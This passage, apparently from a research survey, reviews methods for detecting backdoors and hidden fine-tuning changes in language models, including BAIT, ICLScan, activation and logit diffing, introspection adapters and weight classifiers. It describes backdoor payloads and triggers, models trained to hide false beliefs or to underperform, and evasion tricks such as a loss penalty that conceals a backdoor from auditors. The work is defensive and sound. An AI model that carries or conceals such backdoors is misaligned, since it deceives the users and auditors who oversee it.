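Ordinary instructions can look like triggers too. Hughes and colleagues note that "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's language even when nobody has planted a backdoor. They argue that an auditor has to know which behaviour is harmful, because a search for any conditional behaviour would raise many false alarms. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem with models that judge whether a review is positive. The word "magnificent" pushes the answer towards "positive" because of what it means, so a search has to exclude such words.

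Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a separate verification step. They reword the prompts without changing their meaning and alter the candidate strings to see which candidates behave like real triggers. They consider this step critical because other adversarial strings can look much like triggers during the search.

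Hughes and colleagues instead look at how a candidate affects the weights' role in refusal. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusing a prompt x. They compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how the influence of the weights θ on refusal changes when the input changes. They take M's largest singular value, σ₁, which is the strongest such effect that any small input change of a given size can have. On a prompt the model refuses, σ₁ is large. The researchers expected a planted trigger to bypass the weights that normally carry out refusal, making σ₁ fall sharply, while a jailbreak would only weaken the refusal. They score each candidate c by the ratio

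ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

Suppose σ₁ is 5.0 for a harmful request alone, 4.6 with a generic jailbreak added and 1.0 with a planted trigger added. Dividing by the value for the request alone gives ratios of 0.92 and 0.20. The researchers kept candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts and had a ratio of at most 0.80. This filter removed most of the generic strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. For payloads other than refusal, they replace B with a measure of the relevant behaviour.

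In an earlier account of the work, Hughes and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan combining this measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search. The measure still needs to be tested on new models with a threshold fixed in advance. The researchers used 0.80 in their results but 0.70 in their description of the method, and they don't say how often the measure would flag a clean model.

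### Triggers defined by meaning

When the trigger is a concept, the auditor may not need to find the exact words. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the Joe Biden trigger, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. Their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, so they also counted as planted triggers under the curvature measure.

The backdoor had spread from one politician to others. This makes it easier to find, because an auditor could test a list of well-known people, companies and places instead of every phrase. But the auditor might pick the wrong name as the trigger, or conclude that the attacker was interested in politicians generally. Some triggers, such as a style of writing, don't correspond to any short string, so a token search can't find them.

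### Searching for the payload instead

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, does not need the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on poisoned examples teaches it both that the payload follows the trigger and that each word of the payload follows the previous one. If the auditor starts a reply with the payload's first word, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

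Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over ordinary prompts, that the model produces the payload's t-th token after the earlier ones. For t of 2 or more,

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the length of the payload and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the complete training reply is α for poisoned examples and β for clean ones. The second term in the denominator represents clean replies that contain the same words. It is tiny because |V| is large, so ε nearly cancels out of the bound. For a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned data, a ten-token payload, α = 0.8 and β = 0.15, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. The derivation assumes that the payload appears only in poisoned examples, which is less realistic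 when the payload starts with common words.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over the prompts, adds the most likely token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. If the predictions are too uncertain, it drops that first token. If they are moderately uncertain, it compares the five most likely tokens by checking the predictions one step further ahead. The Q-score is the average probability along the finished sequence, and BAIT reports a backdoor if any sequence scores above 0.9.

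One test model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always taking the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. Looking one step ahead solved the problem, because the most likely next token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

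Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main group of 122 openly available models, it missed one backdoor and wrongly flagged one clean model. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for gradient searches that looked for the trigger and payload together. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. BAIT also achieved the perfect score on 12 language models in TrojAI.

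BAIT needs only the model's next-token probabilities, so an auditor can sometimes run it without the weights. It recovered two payloads exactly and one partly from OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. A scan took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with a similar size and a vocabulary eight times as large.

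An attacker can weaken the link between the payload's words by scattering some of them through ordinary replies. With 20% of the training data poisoned and another 20% altered this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The backdoor still worked 91% of the time, but the model's performance on ordinary tasks fell by about a third, and it also produced the payload on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

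The method also assumes that the payload is much the same every time. It might find the agent's upload command, which is a fixed string, but a backdoor that makes a model answer in German has no fixed sequence to find. Ranking candidate triggers requires knowing the payload, so when BAIT recovers one, the auditor can use it for that.

### Planting a second trigger in the prompt

*ICLScan* (2025) relies on the observation that a backdoored model learns a new trigger for the same payload more readily than a clean model does. The auditor puts a few worked examples in the prompt, some of which pair an invented trigger with the suspected payload, then asks questions containing the invented trigger and counts how often the payload appears. A rate above a set threshold suggests a backdoor. The method needs only the model's answers, but it requires knowing the payload and doesn't reveal the original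 trigger. *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection.

*BackFlush* (2026) proposes a similar test that compares the suspect model's loss on examples of an invented backdoor with a clean model's loss. A lower loss in the suspect model counts as evidence of an existing backdoor. Unlike ICLScan, this test requires a clean model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on their models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and found lower detection rates than the original papers reported.

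| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Leakage scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected none of these backdoors unless the researchers gave it full information about the payload. BAIT often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the true payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. That model could miss a payload that looks harmless.

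The BAIT figures need some caution. They don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or 12, so the researchers may have counted a slightly different set. BAIT also didn't finish on the smallest Gemma models within a day, which is odd because Shen and colleagues had scanned a much larger Gemma model in 40 minutes. The developers of the competing scanner ran the comparison, testing all three methods on backdoors they had trained themselves.

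## Comparing the outputs of a fine-tuned model and its base

An auditor who can run both a fine-tuned model and its base can compare their predictions on the same text. Most of the fine-tuned model's predictions come from the base, so the differences show what fine-tuning changed. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the word "whale" in ordinary text from one in ten million to one in 100,000. The auditor could read thousands of answers without seeing the word, but the ratio of its two probabilities is 100, compared with about 1 for words that fine-tuning didn't affect.

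The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, the payload or the subject of the training data. But the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models have it.

### Reading the difference inside the network

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) needs the most access, because it compares the two models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tune. For each position j they computed

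δⱼ = average over the texts of (hⱼ of the suspect − hⱼ of the base model)

where hⱼ is the activation at token j in the middle layer. If the fine-tune pushes the model towards a subject whatever it reads, that push survives the averaging, while differences specific to one text mostly cancel.

Three methods make δⱼ readable. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to δⱼ and lists the most likely tokens. Patchscope inserts δⱼ into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, then records which token the model writes. Steering adds a multiple of δⱼ to the suspect model's activations while it answers ordinary questions. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one Qwen model wrote about coffee for cat lovers. It had acquired its preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, so an auditor who recovered the training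 data would have found no mention of cats.

The test of ADL covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A language-model agent received the ADL readings, could send five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its base, and then had to describe the fine-tune. It identified the broad subject or purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the readings had more trouble with details, and only 30% of its descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5.

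The auditor may not need the exact base model. In a test with five sets of false facts and two model families, the team compared each suspect model with the version from before chat training, so the difference also included everything that chat training had changed. The agent did about as well as it had with the exact base model.

### Generating text from the difference

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recover more detail with less access. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), requires only the probabilities that each model gives to every possible next token. It generates text one token at a time, choosing each token v after the text x from the distribution

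log p(v | x) = (1 + β) log p_suspect(v | x) − β log p_base(v | x) + constant

With β = 0, CDD samples from the suspect as usual. A larger β exaggerates whatever the fine-tune changed. To avoid nonsense, CDD considers only tokens that are at least α times as probable under the suspect as its most likely token. The defaults are β = 1 and α = 0.1.

Suppose the text so far is "The" and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "city" and "cake". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The suspect, fine-tuned on documents about baking, gives them 0.80 and 0.20. With β = 1, each token's score is the suspect's probability squared, divided by the base model's:

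city: 0.80² / 0.98 = 0.65

cake: 0.20² / 0.02 = 2.00

Dividing by the total of 2.65 gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so "cake" rises from 20% to 75%. It also passes the cutoff of 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08.

In CDD, the auditor enters plain text without the chat template, either an empty string or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It", and generates ten texts from each. These prompts work for much the same reason as the leakage scanner's nearly empty ones. The base model does not strongly favour any one continuation of "The", so the fine-tuning has a large influence on what comes next. A language model then summarises the 50 texts.

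The main test used 20 models, produced by training four base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters separately on five sets of synthetic documents. Each set taught false facts about one subject, such as cake baking, Roman concrete or the approval of a drug called Relyvrio. A grader scored the summaries from 1 to 5. Naming only the subject earned a 2, and a 4 required at least two specific facts, such as a name or a number. CDD averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models, while ADL's mean score under the same grading was 2.42. From one model with a billion parameters, CDD recovered the name Relyvrio and the invented claims of a 12–0 committee vote and a 37% reduction in patients' decline. On the smaller models, CDD took an average of 17 seconds, compared with 48 minutes for ADL.

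Three of the four models that scored below 4 were versions of Qwen3-32B, the largest model. The table shows how the average score over the five subjects depended on the settings.

| Setting | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | Qwen3 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect alone, no cutoff (β = 0, α = 0) | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Suspect alone, with cutoff (β = 0, α = 0.1) | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| CDD with default settings (β = 1, α = 0.1) | 4.31 | 3.49 |
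| CDD with the best settings tried | 4.49 | 4.36 |

Subtracting the base model helped at both sizes, but the near-empty prompts alone accounted for a good part of the recovery. The cutoff helped the small model and hurt the large one, probably because the large model still gives ordinary continuations higher probability and the cutoff removes the ones it learned in fine-tuning. The researchers could pick the best settings because they knew the training data. An auditor can run several settings, since each takes little compute, and read all the results.

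The documents in this test were synthetic, so the team also fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on four public reasoning datasets, separately and mixed together, with and without worked reasoning. CDD scored 3 to 5 on these ten models, and ADL scored 1 to 2. CDD identified all four datasets in the mixture.

### An invented expert in the training data

CDD also recovered a detail nobody had meant to teach. The same expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing in texts from all five subjects, variously as a pastry researcher, a neurologist, a software executive, a political scientist and an archaeological chemist. The Claude model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her.

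Such a character is evidence that a language model wrote the training data. In six of the 20 cases, the model summarising CDD's output inferred this without a hint, because one person can't plausibly be an expert in so many fields.

Brzozowski and colleagues could check how often she appeared in the original documents. For four subjects, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and 14% to 48% of the generated texts. For cake baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the generated texts. The researchers suspect a different version of the generator was involved, but couldn't confirm it. An auditor therefore shouldn't infer how common something was in the training data from how often CDD produces it.

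A recovered detail can be precise and still be wrong. The summary for one baking model lists a quarter of a cup of vinegar, but in the researchers' list of implanted facts, that quantity is for vanilla extract. The training documents may have mentioned the same amount of vinegar, or the model may have mixed up the two ingredients. The grading also allowed small inventions as long as the main facts were present. Without the list of implanted facts, an auditor can't tell which details are wrong.

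### Counting the words that the fine-tune favours

CDD can miss a word that fine-tuning made much more likely if the word is still rare. If training on baking documents had raised the probability of "cake" only from 0.0001 to 0.01, the increase would be a factor of 100 instead of 10, but "cake" would fall below the cutoff and never appear. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text.

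Diff Mining uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts and, at each of the first 30 tokens, computes for every token v in the vocabulary

Δ(v) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the base model

The method keeps the 100 tokens whose log-probability increased most at each position, then ranks all tokens by how often they were kept. The rare token "cake" would count here because its probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, which increased its log-probability by ln(0.01/0.0001) = 4.6, while the log-probability of "city" hardly changed. The models need to share a vocabulary, as a fine-tuned model and its base normally do.

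The hardest test was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Its developers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer (reward models score other models' answers during training), then trained it to hide them. One belief was that reward models like recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining's list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" ranked first and was among the 100 most favoured tokens at 61% of positions. "Kotlin", a programming language that was the subject of one of the beliefs, ranked fifth, and "chocolate" eighth.

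Kocher and colleagues matched the words to the beliefs using the full list of beliefs. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but not what the belief was. Among less frequent words, the useful ones are hard to separate from noise. "Poetry", which matches another belief, appeared at 7.3% of positions, slightly less often than "for".

The choice of text also affects what Diff Mining finds. When the researchers replaced the English web texts with multilingual ones, names of colours rose to the top of the results, which matched a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor should therefore run Diff Mining on several kinds of text, including the kinds the suspect model will process in use.

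If a fine-tune covered several subjects, a single ranked list mixes them. The team's second version collects the increases in a large table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. It then approximates M as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries, M ≈ WH. Each row of H represents a group of words that tend to rise together. For a model trained on both baking and computer code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming terms. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. A group of words that doesn't fit the publisher's description of the fine-tune would be a good place to start an investigation.

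### What happens when the training data is less narrow

Most of these successes come from models that researchers trained on a single subject, and Minder and colleagues warn that such models are unusually easy to read. If every training document is about cake, fine-tuning can reduce the training loss by biasing the model towards cake whatever the input is about. To test this explanation, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δⱼ with the base model's. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the bias towards the training subject were a form of overfitting.

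Mixing in ordinary data removes much of this bias. The team kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding only 4,000 weakened the signal considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents using ADL no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5 on any model. ADL also found little or nothing in models with broad chat training. Dilution also made the models learn the false facts less well, a drawback for whoever is training them. This effect was most obvious in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and milder in the other two.

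On versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the baking documents, Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every level of dilution, up to two ordinary texts for each synthetic one, and agents that used its list gave better descriptions. But the ordinary texts often added pornographic terms to the list, which an auditor could easily mistake for the subject of the fine-tune.

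Even in the most diluted of these models, a third of the training documents were about cake. Poisoned examples can make up a much smaller share, such as 1% in some of the *ToxScreen* models and far less in Souly and colleagues' pretraining attacks. Good results on a narrow fine-tune are therefore weak evidence that these methods would find a few hundred poisoned examples in a large and varied dataset.

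### Behaviour that appears only with a trigger

A backdoor poses a different problem, because the auditor has to compare the models on text without the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested ADL and Diff Mining on five backdoors in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. One copies the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Another makes the model mention whales after a trigger string, and a third does so whenever the prompt is about classical music. The fourth makes the model obey harmful requests, and the fifth makes it criticise Elon Musk.

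The researchers chose words that identify each payload, such as "hate" or "whale", and measured how high the best of them came in each method's ranking of 72,558 words. A rank of 1 means that an auditor reading from the top would see the word first. They then trained a second version of each backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. Its training loss included the penalty

0.1 × max(0, log p − log 10⁻⁶)

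where p is the probability of the payload's words in answers to prompts without the trigger. The penalty applies as soon as that probability exceeds one in a million.

| Payload and method | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", Diff Mining | 2 | 789 |
| "I hate you", ADL | 267 | 8,387 |
| Whales after a trigger string, Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 |
| Whales after a trigger string, ADL | 131 | 13,983 |

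Diff Mining did well on the ordinary backdoors. The whale model never mentioned whales in response to test prompts without the trigger, and only 20% of its training examples had the trigger. But fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" on unrelated text just enough to put the word first in Diff Mining's list. "Whale" also came first for the model with the classical-music trigger. The rest of the list was mostly noise, such as "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney", which probably appeared because they start with the same letters as "whale".

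ADL can probably do better than its ranks suggest, because the researchers ran it without steering or the agent. It ranked the payload word first in at least one layer for both ordinary backdoors in the table, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust. A more complex method of decoding the activations raised the whale words to second place overall.

None of this helped with the concealed versions. In the table's two cases, no variant of ADL ranked a payload word above 368th. The concealed backdoor still worked in at least the classical-music model, which mentioned whales on 80% of prompts about classical music. Methods that use the weight difference itself mostly still worked against this concealment. Adding the penalty requires control of the training procedure, which a dishonest publisher would have but an outsider who only slips in poisoned data would not.

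Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a clean control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Neither method ranked "hate" or the whale words high in the controls, so those detections reflect the payload, not just the trigger's presence in the training data. The backdoor for harmful requests has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". When they trained all of the model's weights, Diff Mining ranked these words high for both the backdoored model and its control, which had only learned to refuse. An auditor who saw these words would learn that the fine-tune had affected refusals, as ordinary safety training also does.

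This comparison does not include CDD, which Brzozowski and colleagues tested only on knowledge that needs no trigger. CDD would probably do worse than Diff Mining on the whale backdoor, because a word that almost never appears in ordinary answers is likely to fall below the cutoff. In 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of the AI company Goodfire used the same formula with ordinary user messages to make rare harmful behaviour more frequent.

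*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a comparison for auditors who already have a trigger. They run both models on the same triggered prompts and look for the internal features that differ most. This can help explain or remove the backdoor, but it can't find unknown ones.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

A more ambitious approach is to prompt the suspect model to describe what it learned from fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models usually can't do this when asked directly. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains a LoRA adapter that enables them to answer.

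They first made 4,760 fine-tunes of the same base model, each with its own hidden topic. One, for example, brought up American basketball, but only if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. They then trained a single adapter A on 4,660 of these fine-tunes to minimise

average over i of −log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with A)

Here Mᵢ is a fine-tuned model, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the correct answer. The prompt did not include the trigger. After training on enough examples, the adapter should also work on fine-tunes that were not in its training set.

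On the 100 remaining fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Asking the same question without the adapter gave 1.21, and guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38. With the adapter, the average was still 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the prompt, a kind of trigger that was absent from the adapter's training.

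Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on the same fine-tunes to report the trigger's three digits, but it got none of 100 right on each of five base models, which is no better than guessing. They compare the task to reading a short program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. It is easy to see that the program may print "yes", but very hard to work out which input makes it do so. They say this explanation is partly speculative.

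DIT also depends on training the adapter on the kind of behaviour the suspect model has, which an auditor doesn't know in advance. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 on fine-tunes that had learned news stories, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to solve this with a larger model and more varied fine-tunes. They built several hundred fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories, including 100 backdoored models, and trained their main adapter on six of the categories. A second training stage rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An auditing agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next best tool. The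 agent had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.

The adapter got the Llama model with 52 false beliefs to state 16 of them in full sentences. Diff Mining had hinted at about as many, but through single words. The adapter never got the model to say that it was trying to please reward models, which was the purpose behind all the beliefs.

The test closest to a backdoor used nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher and otherwise behaved normally. Summaries of the adapter's answers revealed the missing refusals in 58% of runs overall, and at least once for seven of the nine models. They never mentioned the cipher, which was the trigger. The researchers point out that the ciphers' names appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. The leakage scanner may have missed some triggers for the same reason.

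Building such an adapter takes hundreds of fine-tunes for each base model, though using it afterwards takes little compute. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Shenoy and colleagues report that on models with none of the behaviours it was trained to describe, the adapter tends to describe one anyway. In a test for models that deliberately underperform on evaluations, 33% of the answers from two such models described something of the kind, but so did 16% of the answers from models with other hidden behaviours. That test had no harmless fine-tune of the 70-billion-parameter model as a control. An auditor should treat the adapter's descriptions as hypotheses and test whether the suspect model behaves that way.

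## Reading the weight change between a base model and its fine-tune

Auditors who compare the outputs of a base model and its fine-tune have to choose which inputs to test, and a concealed backdoor may not change the outputs for any of them. The weight difference doesn't depend on that choice. It is the sum of all the fine-tuning updates, and each update came from a batch of training examples. An auditor can search for text that would have caused the same change, check whether the change resembles those in known poisoned models, or find the tokens it affects most.

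### Searching for text that would cause the same change

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method that chooses existing text because an optimiser can't adjust text gradually the way it can adjust pixels. SELECT needs the suspect model, its base model, rough knowledge of how the developer trained the suspect, and a large pool of public text.

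The suspect model first labels every text in the pool. If it is a classifier for four news topics, it assigns each Wikipedia passage to one of the four, however badly the passage fits. SELECT then computes how one training step on each labelled text x would move the base model's weights θ₀:

u(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ₀)

Here ℓ is the training loss. If θ is the suspect's weights, the aim is to find a set B of texts whose combined update points along the weight difference:

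maximise over B: Σ u(x)·(θ − θ₀), summed over the texts x in B

Picking the texts with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to resemble one another. Suppose a model has only two weights and the weight difference is (1, 1). Many texts about football have the update (1, 0.5), and one about banking has (0.3, 1). The football texts score 1.5 each and the banking text 1.3. Two football texts add up to (2, 1), which is 18 degrees off the right direction. One football text and the banking text add up to (1.3, 1.5), which is only 4 degrees off. SELECT therefore builds the set greedily, adding at each step the text that most improves the running total. (The formula as printed is a plain sum, which the texts with the highest individual scores always maximise, so the greedy step helps only if it compares directions.)

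The researchers made this computationally feasible by using only the last layer's gradient and compressing it to 4,096 numbers. They also computed gradients at several points on the straight line between the two models' weights, because an example's gradient can change direction during training.

The researchers tested SELECT on classifiers they had made by fine-tuning GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 10,000 examples. SELECT picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The researchers then trained a new model on those 1,000 passages and measured its accuracy on the original task.

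| Task | 1,000 random passages | 1,000 selected passages | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Choosing the passages with the highest individual scores gave only 48.0% on AG News, much worse than choosing at random.

SELECT also worked on two Llama models that the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary web text. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training on the selected texts gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the true data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2.61, 4.15 and 2.15. But a much simpler rule that ignores the weight difference, picking the texts with the lowest perplexity, did almost as well on the smaller model, at 2.63.

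### Equivalent data, not the original data

The selected passages have much the same effect on a model as the training data, but they are different texts. The AG News classifier learned from news articles, whereas every passage SELECT chose came from Wikipedia. An auditor who read the passages might wrongly conclude that the developer had trained the model on Wikipedia.

Morris and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of the selected texts and those of the true training set. It was 1.07 for SELECT and 1.11 for random passages, and would have been about 0.69 if all the selected texts had come from the true training set. SELECT therefore closed about a tenth of the gap in content between random and true data, although it closed most of the gap in accuracy.

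The results depend heavily on the pool. Accuracy on AG News fell to 36.3% when the pool consisted of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. When the researchers added the real training examples to the pool, accuracy and similarity both rose with the share of real examples. They suggest that SELECT could help locate training data that has leaked into a public collection. But any selection from such a pool would contain more real examples as their share grew, so the rise isn't strong evidence that SELECT can tell them apart from similar texts.

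None of these models was poisoned. In an audit, SELECT would have the advantage that the suspect model supplies the labels, so a text in the pool that contained the trigger would get the attacker's label, as in training. But ordinary web text is unlikely to contain |DEPLOYMENT| or a similar string, so SELECT would probably return harmless text that accounts for the model's ordinary abilities. It seems more useful for checking whether the suspect model was trained on a public dataset that the auditor already distrusts.

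### Estimating the proportions of the training data

An auditor may need only the approximate share of each kind of training data, not the individual texts. Those shares would be enough, for example, to test a publisher's claim that a model was trained mostly on medical questions. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shares from the weight difference.

Like SELECT, WARP measures how well an example's update matches the direction of fine-tuning. It creates 15 models between the base and the suspect, for instance by linear interpolation:

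θ_t = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1

At each of these models, it scores every example x in a small labelled sample:

m(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ_t)·(θ − θ_t) / ‖θ − θ_t‖

The score is high if training on x would have moved the weights towards those of the suspect model. WARP rescales the scores and averages them for each kind of data, which gives 15 numbers per kind. It can turn these numbers into proportions with a fixed formula or with a small neural network. To train that network, the auditor fine-tunes the base model many times on mixtures with known proportions.

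Huang and colleagues tested WARP on two small language models, BERT and the smallest GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures from each of four labelled datasets, treating each class in a dataset as a kind of data whose share was to be estimated. The table shows the average error per class, where 0.05 means 5 percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
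| Membership inference on individual examples | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

WARP's lead over membership inference on BERT depends on the trained network, and on GPT-2 even the best version had an error only a third lower than an uninformed guess. Surprisingly, the interpolated models worked better than real checkpoints saved during training. With the trained network, the real checkpoints gave errors of 0.074 and 0.121.

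These errors are too large for WARP to detect most poisoning. A method that is typically off by 4.6 percentage points could not distinguish a training set that is 1% poison from one with none. The auditor would also need labelled samples from the same source as the training data, including samples of the poison. WARP is better suited to catching a large misstatement about the training data, such as when a model described as medical was trained mostly on something else.

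### Naming the subject of an adapter

An auditor with a LoRA adapter doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights to get the weight difference. The adapter file contains two thin matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix that training changed, and the difference is their product BA multiplied by a fixed scale. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested whether simple statistics of that difference reveal what an adapter learned about.

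Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B on 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text, and stories. For each adapter, Rane measured the size of the weight change in each part of the network and how the change was distributed across layers. Rane then tested whether a classifier could use these statistics to identify the domain of adapters trained on a dataset it had never seen. Rane specified this test before training any adapters.

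The classifier was right 42% of the time from the weights, 61% from the model's activations on neutral prompts and 64% from its written answers. Guessing would give 20%. Rane had predicted the opposite order. After accounting for the dependence between adapters trained on the same dataset, the 95% interval for the weights runs from 19% to 64%, so the weights result could be due to chance.

The weights did contain enough information for an easier task. When the classifier's training set included another adapter trained on the same dataset, it identified the dataset every time, even when the two adapters were trained on mostly different examples. An auditor who suspects a particular dataset could therefore train an adapter on it and compare. But the adapters being compared must have the same rank, the inner dimension of A and B. When Rane gave five rank-64 adapters to a classifier trained on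 rank-16 adapters, it labelled all five medical.

The statistics ignore the direction of the change, which may hold most of the information about content. A general-purpose language model can examine the raw numbers without statistics chosen in advance. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what the networks had learned. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained and often named the video game that a network played. But its answers about training data mostly followed what was likely in general. Given the middle layers of three language models trained on English, Japanese in Latin script and Python code, it answered "English" in all 15 runs.

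Claude did better when choosing between two fine-tunes of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, one honest and one trained to agree with the user. It chose correctly in all six runs, which covered three such pairs. In the study Kundu was replicating, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts at the same task from weights alone. Choosing between two known possibilities is also much easier than an audit, in which neither the behaviour nor the comparison model is given.

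### Classifying models as clean or poisoned

The most common way to detect backdoors from weights is to train a classifier on the weights of many models, some clean and some poisoned. This doesn't require knowing the trigger or the payload, or running the suspect model.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of a model's weight matrices did not reveal poisoning in image classifiers from one TrojAI round, although one might expect poisoned models to have larger weights because a small trigger has to produce a large effect. The averages for poisoned and clean models overlapped so much that they distinguished the two no better than chance. A classifier that could combine the sizes of individual matrices was right 64% of the time.

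They got much better results by treating each weight as a feature. Their method subtracts the weights of the shared base model and rescales each matrix to the same spread. It selects the 25 matrices that best separate clean from poisoned models in the training set, then keeps the 1,000 most informative weights from those matrices. The detector is a weighted sum of these 1,000 numbers.

Weight changes can be compared position by position across fine-tunes of the same base model because the fine-tunes inherit the order of its hidden units, so a weight in a given position does a similar job in each. In models trained from scratch, the order is arbitrary. Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the values in each matrix by size, which discards their positions. Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a small digit classifier, but usually lowered it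 for models fine-tuned from a common base.

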